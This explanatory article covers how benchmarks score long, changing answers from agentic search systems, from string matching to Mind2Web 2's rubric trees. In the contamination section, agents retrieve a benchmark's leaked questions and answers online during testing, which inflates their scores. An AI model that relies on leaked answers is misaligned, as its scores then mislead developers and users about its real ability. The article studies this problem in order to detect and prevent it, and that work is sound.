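# Evaluating long, time-varying answers from agentic search systems when no single reference answer exists

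## What agentic search systems produce and what a benchmark must measure

An agentic search system is an AI system that plans a web search, runs many queries, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer with links to its sources. Google launched a product of this type in late 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025, with Perplexity and xAI's Grok soon after, according to *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal et al., 2025). Companies sell the more thorough versions as "deep research". A deep research report is a long answer with citations, usually divided into sections. Such answers are hard to score because they can run to thousands of words, very different ones can be equally right, and the right ones can change from week to week.

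### From the request to the report

A search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the user has to find the answer in them. The running example here is a constructed request: "Find three hotels in Lisbon under 150 euros a night for next weekend, with a link for each." With a search engine, the user opens a few booking sites, sets the dates, filters by price, checks that each room is free on both nights and copies the links. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web search tasks, people who did thirty of the tasks by hand visited 110 pages per task on average.

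An agentic search system takes over that work. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes one example. The user states the desired outcome and can name websites or upload files, and ChatGPT drafts a research plan that the user can edit. The user can follow the search as it runs and interrupt to change its focus. The finished report opens with a table of contents, a list of the sources and a history of the search. For quick facts, OpenAI recommends ordinary search, which gives a short summary with links.

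Between planning and writing its report, the system repeatedly reads a page, updates its picture of what it still lacks, and searches again. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), deep research systems increasingly share this cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. OpenAI trained the first version of its deep research system on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI credits that training for the model's ability to backtrack and react to what it finds.

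Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 design in which a lead agent writes a plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more information. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent uses the documents and the draft report to decide where each citation belongs. Because the links are added after the text is written, a claim could in principle be linked to a source that doesn't support it, which is one reason to check citations separately from everything else.

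These systems do more searching than a user would retrace. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, gives about 80 search queries for a typical task and up to about 160 for the more thorough version. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60. The distinction between search engines and agents is also becoming less clear. Google wrote in its April 2026 announcement, *Deep Research Max*, that the same infrastructure powers research features in Google Search.

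### The basic terms

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems or track one system over time. In the simplest kind, each question has a stored reference answer, and a program or a person compares the system's output with it. This works well when the question has one short, settled answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a company's revenue in a particular quarter.

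Nobody can store the three right hotels in Lisbon in the same way. What the author of the benchmark can write down beforehand is a rubric: a list or tree of criteria that an answer must meet, where each criterion is one requirement, usually judged yes or no. A rubric for the hotel request might look like this:

- The answer names three different hotels.
- Each hotel is in Lisbon.
- Each has a room free on both nights.
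- Each costs less than 150 euros a night.
- Each comes with a link to a page where the user can confirm the price.

A few lines of code can check the number of hotels. Other criteria require reading the answer and the linked pages. Benchmarks mostly leave that to a judge, a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion or which of two outputs is better.

A citation is a link or reference attached to a claim in an answer so that the reader can check it. Source support is whether the cited page contains the claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. If an answer says that a hotel charges 140 euros, this may be true even though the link leads to a home page without any prices. The claim may also be false even though the source supports it, for example when the answer cites a travel article from last spring that gives 140 euros but the hotel now charges 180.

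Writing even a short rubric reveals ambiguities in the request. On a Wednesday, "next weekend" can mean the one three days away or the one after it, and the limit of 150 euros may or may not include taxes. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, because any ambiguity in the task adds noise to the scores. Benchmark designers have to settle these points before running the first system, and they should state their decisions in the request that systems receive.

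### Three properties that often occur together

Hotel searches, product comparisons and travel plans tend to have long answers, several right answers and answers that go out of date. These three difficulties often occur together, but each can occur alone, as these constructed requests illustrate.

| Request | Needs a long answer | Several different answers are right | Right answers change with time |
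|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the Moon have phases? | yes | no | no |
| Name a novel by José Saramago. | no | yes | no |
| What is the temperature in Lisbon right now? | no | no | yes |
| Find three hotels in Lisbon under 150 euros a night for next weekend, with a link for each. | no | yes | yes |
| Plan a long weekend in Lisbon next month, with a hotel, day trips and costs. | yes | yes | yes |

Length is the most visible of the three properties. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, defines a long-form question as one that needs several sentences of explanation or reasoning and that no single fact can settle. Why the Moon has phases is such a question, although every good answer to it has the same content. When answers differ only in wording, a judge can look for the same few points in each, so they are a smaller problem for a benchmark than answers that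 differ in content.

Answer length also depends as much on the system as on the request. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), people averaged 186 words on the thirty tasks they attempted, a subset of the benchmark, while OpenAI's Operator averaged 160 and Gemini Deep Research 3,357. Gemini's longer answers did not score best; the top-scoring system, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 559 words. Java and colleagues argue that deep research is defined by the breadth of the search, not the length of the report. As a rough threshold, they propose any request that would take an ideal human expert more than ten minutes. Whether a request qualifies then depends on the state of the web. A request to list every Oscar-winning film adapted from a book by a woman, for example, may no longer qualify once somebody publishes a page with exactly that list.

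The film example also shows that a laborious search can have only one right answer, the complete list. The hotel request is an easier search with far more right answers. If forty hotels meet the conditions that weekend, any three of them make a correct answer, so there are 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 correct answers. Two systems that each picked three of the forty at random would have no hotel in common about 79 percent of the time. Real systems do not pick at random, and those that consult the same booking sites will probably choose many of the same hotels. But the request doesn't require any overlap, so two users can receive completely different lists that are both correct.

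A month later both lists may be wrong, even though neither system made a mistake. "Next weekend" then refers to other dates, when some of the six hotels have no rooms and others charge more than 150 euros. Checking the original dates hardly helps, because booking pages do not normally show prices for past nights, so the links no longer confirm either list. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *EverydayBench*: a request for a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Several products qualify, and a change in price or stock can disqualify one that was a good recommendation when the system made it.

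Answers expire at very different rates, so *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) drops the usual division of questions into stable and changing ones. Its dataset labels the expected time until an answer changes and, separately, whether that pace stays the same across contexts. A hotel price might hold for a week in a quiet February but only an hour during a big conference. The date is therefore part of a benchmark task, as the budget is. Even a short answer with only one correct value can expire quickly. The answer to the temperature question is a single number, and a stored copy is useless by the evening.

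### Four things a reader needs to learn from a score

Readers need to know what a score of 62 out of 100 on such a benchmark measures. The benchmark should assess whether an answer meets the requirements, whether its sources support its claims, whether it omits anything important, and whether the user can work with it.

The requirements are the easiest to define because the user stated most of them. Huang and colleagues wrote theirs in advance for 77 everyday tasks, on the principle that a benchmark should "fix the standard of completion, not the solution". In a task about renting a studio apartment, the system may recommend any one to three properties. A program recalculates the monthly cost of each and compares it with the user's limit, without judging which apartment is best.

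Checking whether sources support a claim requires reading the cited pages. If a page fails to load, its support for the claim can't be checked, so Huang and colleagues count the claim as unverified, not false. Among the 23 configurations they tested in 2026, even the high scorers lost more points in the research category than in any other, often because a claim went beyond what the cited page supported.

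Omissions are harder to score because nothing in the text shows what is missing, and the user may never have asked for it. Huang and colleagues had their curators write down needs that a request implies but doesn't state. In their example, someone who moves from Florida to Minnesota needs advice on the cold. A careful answer to the Lisbon request would perhaps mention that the cheapest of the three rates is non-refundable. But reasonable people will list different needs, so a completeness score depends partly on who made the list. Anthropic warns that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

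Usability concerns the answer as a whole. An answer that scatters three suitable hotels, with good links, through an essay on the city's neighbourhoods would meet every criterion in the rubric above and still annoy someone who wanted to book a room. Huang and colleagues judge usability only by observable properties of the answer, such as whether the user can see the trade-offs between options. They leave out the user's personal satisfaction and unstated preferences.

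No single measurement covers all four. Code can count and calculate but cannot detect that an important warning is missing. A citation check will pass a short, accurate answer that ignores half of the request. A judge that reads the whole report and gives one grade may miss a broken link or an extra ten euros. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research reports, divides quality into six dimensions and concludes that "no single evaluation protocol is sufficient". For research agents, Anthropic recommends combining checks of whether retrieved sources back the claims, whether key facts appear, and whether the sources are authoritative.

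When Anthropic's engineers built their research system, they tried several judges, each for a different component, and found that one call to one model with one prompt gave the most consistent results and agreed best with people. That prompt still listed five separate criteria (factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools), so the finding supports making fewer judge calls but not measuring fewer things.

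A score for the final answer also doesn't show how the system reached it. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) finds that researchers still test agentic retrieval mainly with question-answering benchmarks that predate agents, and that final-answer scores do not show how often a system searched, when it stopped or which steps it needed. Developers therefore lose useful information. But a benchmark that accepted only one route would repeat the mistake of accepting only one stored answer, because one system may consult three sources and another ten, and both may find suitable hotels.

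Combining the four questions into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of failure. For the Lisbon request, one answer might list three affordable hotels but include a dead link, while another might have three working links but include a hotel that is too expensive at 165 euros. Which answer ranks higher depends on the weights. Huang and colleagues score each part of a result from 1 to 5 and pass a task only if the weighted total reaches 85 percent and no part scores below 3, so an excellent comparison cannot make up for a part that is mostly missing.

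## Why comparison with a fixed answer fails

The easiest way to score an answer is to compare it with a stored reference answer. Benchmarks commonly do this in four ways: checking for an exact match, testing whether the output contains the reference, measuring word overlap, and having a model judge the output against the reference. All four work tolerably for outputs of a few words but poorly for reports.

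### Matching strings and counting words

Suppose a benchmark asks for the cheapest hotel in one Lisbon neighbourhood on a given night and stores the reference answer "Hotel Andorinha" (an invented hotel). An exact match test gives a point only if the output equals the reference. Evaluators usually normalise both texts first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes the usual method, which comes from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and involves converting text to lower case, deleting punctuation and articles, and collapsing repeated spaces. "The Hotel Andorinha." then matches, but "It is the Hotel Andorinha" does not. A "contains" test is looser and passes any output that includes the reference string.

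Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Each reference word counts once, so repeating the hotel's name does not raise the score. If a 1,000-word report names the hotel, both reference words appear, so recall is 2/2 = 1. Precision is 2/1,000 = 0.002, and F1 is 2 × 0.002 × 1 / 1.002, or about 0.004. For any output of *n* words that contains both reference words, F1 is 4 / (*n* + 2), so the score depends only on length.

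| Output | Is it right? | Exact match | Contains | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hotel Andorinha" | yes | pass | pass | 1 |
| "It is the Hotel Andorinha" | yes | fail | pass | 0.67 |
| "Hotel Cegonha" | no | fail | fail | 0.5 |
| 1,000 words that recommend Hotel Andorinha | yes | fail | pass | 0.004 |
| 1,000 words that reject Hotel Andorinha and recommend Hotel Cegonha | no | fail | pass | 0.004 |

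F1 scores the wrong two-word answer about 125 times higher than the correct report, because both hotels have "Hotel" in their names. The "contains" test does not distinguish a recommendation from a rejection. This matters more for agentic search systems than for older ones, since a thorough report often names rejected options. A report that listed every hotel in the neighbourhood would also pass.

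Researchers had measured the problem on short answers before long reports became common. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) judged the outputs of several systems by hand and concluded that exact match severely underestimates their accuracy, mostly because of differences in wording. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), human evaluators rated about 80 percent of GPT-4's and Bing Chat's answers on Natural Questions correct, while string matching gave them 61.8 and 65.4 percent. String matching also ranked the five tested models in a different order, so its errors affect comparisons between models as well as their individual scores.

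Word overlap is still a poor measure when the reference is longer. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared four open models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with reference summaries. Average scores on BLEU-1, roughly the share of an answer's words that also appear in the reference, ranged from 0.57 to 7.58 percent. The largest model did not score higher than models less than half its size. The study takes this as a sign that larger models don't give better answers, but scores this low may reflect little more than each model's phrasing.

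Exact match is still used as a first filter. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training agents, a program compares each search answer with a list of accepted strings and calls a model judge only when nothing matches. This saves money, and it is safe when answers are so short that a match leaves little doubt that they are correct.

### A model judge with a stored answer

A model judge removes most of the trouble with wording. In the standard protocol, set out in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference and the output, and decides whether the output is correct according to the reference. A good judge can find the recommendation in a 1,000-word report and recognize that Hotel Andorinha appears only as a rejected option. The judge must go by the reference even when its own knowledge conflicts with it, and the paper documents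 failures in which that knowledge interferes with the verdict.

The more serious limit is that the reference can omit correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges who have only a reference give these answers low scores. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all make the same mistake. In law, different arguments can lead to acceptable results. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that a judge on the BenGER benchmark disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different path from the reference solution's.

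Dropping the reference makes judges less reliable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* cites evidence that judges without one tend to accept wrong answers. *SoK* adds that such judges agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves.

Sometimes a gap in the reference shows up in the results. During the building of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which alerted researchers that it was missing from their list of expected answers. But the request for three Lisbon hotels has 9,880 correct answers, and a judge that compares outputs with one stored trio will reject the other 9,879. The rejected answers will differ from each other, so nobody will see a pattern.

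### BrowseComp's solution and its price

BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, keeps the stored answer and restricts the questions. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how annotators wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by starting with a known fact and adding conditions until that fact was the only solution. They then checked that five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models of the time, including OpenAI's deep research agent, failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the annotators added further conditions. The resulting questions are hard to solve, but a grader who has the answer can quickly check an output against it.

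This method assumes that each question has only one correct answer, which is hard to confirm. The question writer knows that the stored answer meets every condition but cannot search the whole web to rule out others. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) looked for documents to support each answer and removed 13 questions that were ambiguous or had several valid answers. It also found errors. For example, one question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

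The larger drawback is that few people ask such questions. *Search Arena* (2025) sorted users' prompts to search-augmented models into nine categories, including recommendation, analysis and guidance, and found that only 19.3 percent were factual lookups. The study describes BrowseComp's prompts as investigative challenges, whereas users mostly want immediate practical help. A BrowseComp score therefore measures persistence in searching, which helps users, but not the ability to compare options, judge how much detail to give or notice needs that the user did not mention.

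Benchmark designers sometimes start from real requests but still end up with short answers. For *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), annotators collected questions from forums and social media and found most of them open-ended. They rewrote these into closed questions whose answers do not change over time, so that simple string matching could score the 374 tasks. A rewritten task is sent back if more than half of the required abilities and environments no longer match the original, so up to half can change. The hotel request might become "Which Lisbon hotel occupies a former convent and opened in the same year as a certain bridge?" A system can answer that without checking prices or availability. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of Korean browsing questions, also accepts only questions with a single answer that stays the same.

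### References that are lists

One compromise between storing a single answer and storing none is to store a list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 prompts, most of which ask for every item that meets some conditions, such as all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85 percent. If *S* is the set of items in the output and *G* the reference set, precision is |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*| and recall is |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|. A judge decides whether each item in the output means the same as an item in the reference. F1 here counts items, whereas the older measure counted words, so the length of the surrounding text no longer affects the score.

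A list can be wrong and still have a high F1. In one of the paper's examples, an answer names the eight planets and adds Pluto, which gives a precision of 8/9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sort every output into one of four classes: fully correct, partially correct, fully incorrect, and correct with extra items. The last class includes hedging, where an agent adds doubtful items to be sure of including the right ones. For a question with a single answer, "Canberra or Sydney" counts as a failure. In January 2026 the best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an F1 of 81.9 percent but gave exactly the right list on only 66.1 percent of prompts.

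The year before, Java and colleagues had applied precision and recall to answers with supporting details in LiveDRBench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Each reference is a list of claims, and a claim may have subclaims, such as a material and the paper that reports its properties. A claim scores 0 if it is wrong, and otherwise it scores the share of its subclaims that are right. Suppose an answer makes four claims and three are correct. Of those three, one has all its subclaims right, one has half and one has none. The four claims then score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so precision is 1.5/4 = 0.375. If the reference holds five claims, recall is 1.5/5 = 0.3 and F1 is 0.33. A stricter variant uses the lowest claim score instead of the average, so this answer would score 0.

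A correct material with an invented source earns no credit, because the system may have produced the name from its training rather than from research. On the materials tasks, OpenAI's deep research system had an F1 of 0.735 for the papers and 0.504 for the materials, but only 0.314 when both had to be right. Its overall F1 of 0.55 was the highest among the systems Java and colleagues tested in 2025.

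Reference lists have gaps too. When a system finds a valid item that is missing from the reference, precision falls because the item counts as an error, and recall gives no credit for it. Java and colleagues dealt with this by reading every claim from every tested system and adding the correct ones to the reference before the final scoring. This is fair to those systems, but a system tested a year later will lose points for any valid item that none of them found, unless somebody repeats the process.

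A list works as a reference when the user wants every item, facts settle what belongs on it, and a date or named source fixes its contents. DeepSearchQA's prompts are designed to meet these conditions, with phrases such as "use World Bank data from 2023". Gupta and colleagues still warn that an answer can go out of date if a source page disappears or changes. The Lisbon request doesn't meet these conditions. Against a reference of forty hotels, a perfect answer with three hotels has a precision of 1, a recall of 3/40 and an F1 of 0.14. A benchmark could score precision alone and count the hotels separately, but it would still need a complete list of qualifying hotels for the day the system ran. Code can rebuild some references at evaluation time if a reliable data source exists.

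### Answers that a model can give without searching

Even with a sound reference, a correct answer does not prove that the system searched for it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models without search tools on questions from four existing benchmarks. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average across all pairs of model and benchmark was 38.9 percent, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions. Allowing four attempts raises these figures, but 44.5 percent is still high for questions that annotators wrote to require many web searches.

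Search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points to 73.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4 to 69.8. A reader who saw only the final scores would think the two models were equally good at searching.

The researchers also let models search a document collection from which they had removed every page that supported the right answer. The average score was 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent without any search. In a separate analysis of search queries, more than half began with the model's own guesses. From these two results, the researchers concluded that the models use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect. The removal test alone is weaker evidence for this, because the remaining collection included deliberately misleading pages, and because a system that withholds a guess it cannot confirm, as many users would prefer, would also score low.

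LiveBrowseComp is a set of 335 questions, each with at least one clue from the 90 days before its construction. The clues come from databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and a filter removes widely reported events. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, all eleven tested models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed.

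| Model | BrowseComp (rank of 11) | LiveBrowseComp (rank of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 (1) | 41.5 (2) |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 (2) | 43.2 (1) |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 (4) | 33.9 (7) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 (9) | 28.0 (11) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 (11) | 37.6 (6) |

To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people, who solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones. The similar scores make prior knowledge the most likely explanation for most of the drop. The models' ranking changed moderately between the two benchmarks. The top three stayed the same, but the rank correlation is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. BrowseComp is therefore still useful for identifying which systems are strong overall, but much less useful for comparing two mid-ranked systems.

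"Live" refers to the clues. Before writing questions, the researchers discarded all events with outcomes that might still change, such as box-office totals and league standings. One example question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and has the answer "2020".

### Answers that an agent finds online

An agent that can browse may also come across a benchmark's published questions, and sometimes the answers, on dataset hosts, exam-preparation sites and forums during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of this contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*.

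| Type | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results that link to a dataset host, an exam site or the benchmark by name | Pattern matching on the web addresses |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer | The longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, divided by the question's length |
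| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its answer | A model judge reads the page |

The researchers checked the judge for explicit answers against human labels. On one small dataset, everything it flagged was a real leak, and it found 83.3 percent of the leaks. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, people reviewed only the flagged cases and confirmed 94.85 percent of them, so the share of leaks it missed there is unknown. The study probably undercounts contamination, because the judge misses some leaks and the address patterns cover only sites the researchers thought of.

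Most of the experiments used the open system Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent retrieved the explicit answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. On MedQA, the agent's current prediction was right in 8 percent of cases before it opened a page containing the explicit answer and in 90 percent immediately afterwards. The first figure is low partly because a turn without a prediction counted as wrong.

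The effect on total scores is smaller. The study reports an inflation of up to 4 percent on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 (24.8 percent) and on the 77 where it met no sign of the benchmark (20.8 percent). But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions, and without them its accuracy would be 23.3 percent, 1.5 points lower. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the search results only linked to suspicious sites, and the study finds that such links do not reliably help. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with such links, perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions.

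Commercial systems do not reveal their full search histories, so the researchers compared the pages that three of them visited with the first 100 MedQA questions and confirmed each match by hand. Gemini Deep Research had visited a page containing both question and answer for 60 of the 100, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu Deep Research for none. Gemini answered 99 percent correctly with web search and 97 percent without it, so the questions were too easy for this exposure to raise its score much. Valyu seems to have had no matches because of the sources it searches, such as the medical literature database PubMed. On a different benchmark, with questions drawn from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78 percent.

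BrowseComp has the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes corrections made after the company improved its detection of leaked or otherwise unintended solutions. Three more cases in the best single-agent run lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a multi-agent run, the company found eleven cases, blocked the pages and reran those questions. Eight of the eleven answers were still correct, so an agent that finds a leaked answer does not always need it.

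Wang and colleagues recommend publishing search histories, restricting access to benchmark files, and testing all agents in a closed environment, such as a saved copy of the web.

### Replacing the questions

New questions can address both prior knowledge and leaked answers, but writing them by hand is slow. LiveBrowseComp needed trained annotators, and three more people then tried to solve each question. Questions that any of them solved within 30 minutes were discarded. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this work so that the questions can be replaced regularly. One agent gathers recent facts from the web and writes a question. Another discards facts that it cannot confirm or that are too well known. A third maps the reasoning that the question requires, looks for shortcuts and tells the first agent how to revise it. The loop runs at least five times for each question,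 and the answer must rest on information that appeared after January 1, 2026.

The first edition has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Human testers solved 22 percent within two hours per question. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 46.2 percent with web tools and 9.0 percent without them. Prior knowledge therefore contributes much less than on BrowseComp, though more than on LiveBrowseComp, possibly because the questions combine recent facts with older ones. The cutoff date will need to move because models trained on 2026 data will have seen some of the answers.

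Automation reduces accuracy somewhat. When people checked a sample of 400 questions against the collected evidence, 87.8 percent passed every test. The rest had some flaw in the evidence or the wording. These flaws matter little for the gap between scores of 46 and 9, but they could easily change the order of two systems three points apart. Replacing the questions also makes scores hard to compare over time. A rise from 46 to 50 percent between two editions may mean a better system or easier questions, and the only way to find out is to run the old system on the new edition.

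The benchmark's check for uniqueness can miss questions that have many right answers. Six models answer each question three times, and if more than 80 percent of the 18 attempts agree on an answer that differs from the stored one, the researchers assume that the question has several right answers and discard it. This catches a question with one popular alternative. But if a question has hundreds of right answers, the attempts scatter, no alternative comes near 80 percent, and the question stays in the benchmark with nearly every correct answer marked wrong. The request for three Lisbon hotels would pass this check, and only the separate test for clear and unambiguous wording might keep it out.

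## Checking an answer against a tree of yes-or-no requirements

A benchmark can score answers to a request for three Lisbon hotels without a stored list of correct hotels, because the request states the city, dates and price limit. *Mind2Web 2*, built by researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon, relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. Each of its 130 tasks has a tree of yes-or-no requirements and a program that works through the tree for any answer. BrowseComp also relies on this, but only for questions with a single answer.

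The researchers use a shopping list as an example. A user with $200 to $600 to spend wants five white pieces from IKEA: a wardrobe with two doors, a bed frame, a floor lamp, a desk and a chair. Prices and stock change, and many different lists would be acceptable. The main branches of the tree for this task are the total price and the five pieces. The wardrobe branch divides into four yes-or-no questions, the leaves of the tree: is it from IKEA, is the price in the answer accurate, is it white, and does it have two doors? Each leaf gets a 1 or a 0. The program combines the leaf scores into a score for their parent node and continues upwards to the root, which holds the score for the whole task.

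A simpler design would give the whole answer to one model and ask for a grade. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), such one-pass judges favour long texts and texts that resemble their own, cannot check claims against the world, and produce coarse scores when they must weigh many criteria at once. A tree gives the model one small question at a time, and saved copies of the cited pages let it check claims against evidence.

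### Following one answer through the judge agent

Suppose a system answers the Lisbon request with 400 words that name three hotels, each with a price and a link. In Mind2Web 2, the judge agent for each task is a Python script prepared for that task alone. Because prices can change, the team saves the text and screenshots of every cited page before the script runs. If a website blocks automated visitors, a person opens the page and saves it by hand.

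The script first has a model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the published experiments) read the answer and fill in a form with each hotel's name, price and link. The model is told not to add or infer anything. If the answer gives no price, the field stays empty, and a link counts only if it appears in the text. Without these rules, the model might supply a hotel's web address from memory and so repair the answer it is supposed to assess.

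The later checks test only the contents of the form, although the model also receives the task and the full answer as context. If the answer mentions a rooftop pool that the hotel doesn't have, the system loses no points, because the user never asked about a pool. The tree measures whether the answer fulfils the request, and a long report can contain many false statements that the form doesn't cover.

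Other checks don't need a web page. Ordinary code can test whether a field is empty. The model handles small judgments, such as whether two spellings refer to the same hotel. A few tasks use outside services, for example Google Maps to measure the distance between two addresses.

The remaining checks compare a claim with the page the answer cites for it. The model receives the claim, such as that a room costs 140 euros a night, and the page's text and screenshots, and decides whether the page supports the claim. It is allowed to ignore small differences in spelling, but it must base its verdict on the page. If the page is irrelevant or does not load, the claim counts as unsupported. *EverydayBench* treats pages that fail to load less strictly. If an answer cites two pages for one claim, Mind2Web 2 requires only one of them to support it.

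Other benchmarks, such as *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web-browsing tasks, also make a separate model call for each requirement. The *Odysseys* judge sees the agent's actions and the screenshots from its run, which show what the agent did. A judge that reads the cited pages instead checks what a user could confirm afterwards, and those pages are available even for commercial products that hide most of their search history.

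*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reserves that term for judges that gather evidence, verify something specific or reassess an earlier judgment, and then use the result. The order of the checks may be fixed, or the judge may choose each check after seeing the last result. The paper calls the fixed kind procedural, and Mind2Web 2's scripts are of this kind. A fixed script applies the same checks to every answer, so the scores of different systems are comparable. But it cannot adapt to what it finds, for example by clicking on a hotel's page when the price is hidden until then.

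### Combining the checks into one score

Every child of a node in the tree is either critical or non-critical. Let *K*(*v*) be the set of critical children of a node *v*, and *N*(*v*) the set of non-critical ones. The score *s*(*v*) follows from the scores of the children:

- *s*(*v*) = 0 if any child in *K*(*v*) scores below 1.
- *s*(*v*) = (1 / |*N*(*v*)|) × the sum of the scores in *N*(*v*), if every child in *K*(*v*) scores 1 and *N*(*v*) is not empty.
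- *s*(*v*) = 1 if every child in *K*(*v*) scores 1 and *N*(*v*) is empty.

Under this rule, called "gate-then-average", a critical child sets its parent's score to 0 unless it passes in full, so a critical branch that scores 0.9 has the same effect as one that scores 0. When the parent also has non-critical children, passing a critical check earns no points. In the furniture task, the total price is critical and the five pieces are non-critical. If the total is within the budget and three of the five pieces pass, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. If the total is $650, which is over the budget, the score is 0 even when every piece is right.

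For the Lisbon request, each hotel can be a non-critical branch with three critical checks: it is in Lisbon, it has a room free on both nights, and the linked page shows a price below 150 euros. Suppose one hotel costs 165 euros. Eight of the nine checks pass, a share of 0.89. In the tree, however, the expensive hotel scores 0 and the other two score 1, so the root scores 2/3 = 0.67.

| Answer | Checks passed | Mean of all checks | Tree score | Full success |
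|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hotels meet every condition | 9 of 9 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| One hotel is too expensive | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.67 | no |
| One hotel fails all three checks | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| Each hotel fails one check | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0 | no |

The last two answers fail the same number of checks, but one gives the user two usable hotels and the other gives none. The rule is meant to score them differently, because the researchers allow partial credit only for progress that is useful to the user, and a hotel that meets two of three conditions is not useful. The rule treats near misses like any other failure, so a room at 151 euros loses as much credit as a hotel in Porto.

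*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses the plain mean instead. A requirement fails if any of its prerequisites fails, and the partial score is the fraction of requirements passed, so the answer with one expensive hotel would score 0.89. This score is useful to a developer who wants to know how close a system came, but the tree score is closer to what a traveller would think of the answer.

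Mind2Web 2 computes a system's partial score, which is the average root score over all tasks, and its success rate, which is the share of tasks with a root score of exactly 1. The gap between the two grows with the number of items in a task. If a system gets each hotel right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, its expected partial score on the Lisbon task is 0.8, but it gets all three right only 51 percent of the time. With five pieces of furniture and the same accuracy, full success falls to 33 percent. Because the success rate depends on how many things the tasks ask for, comparing it across benchmarks means little.

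The shape of the tree also sets the weights, because all non-critical children of a node count equally. Suppose the Lisbon user also wants an airport transfer. If the transfer is beside a branch that contains the three hotels, it is worth half of the score and each hotel a sixth. If all four are on the same level, each is worth a quarter. An answer with three good hotels and no transfer scores 0.5 in the first tree and 0.75 in the second. PaperBench, which uses expert-written trees to grade attempts to replicate AI research, assigns explicit weights instead.

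### Checks that depend on earlier ones

Some checks make sense only after others have passed. The researchers' example is a task to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address. If the system finds the wrong paper, its author's address is useless. A rubric writer can mark the parent node of such checks as sequential, so that if one child fails, every later child fails too.

Putting checks in sequence is different from making them critical. With three non-critical steps under a sequential parent, a system that completes the first two and fails the last scores 0.67, while one that fails the first scores 0. If the steps were critical, both systems would score 0. If the steps were independent, a system that failed only the first would still score 0.67. The script also saves money by skipping any check that an earlier failure has already decided.

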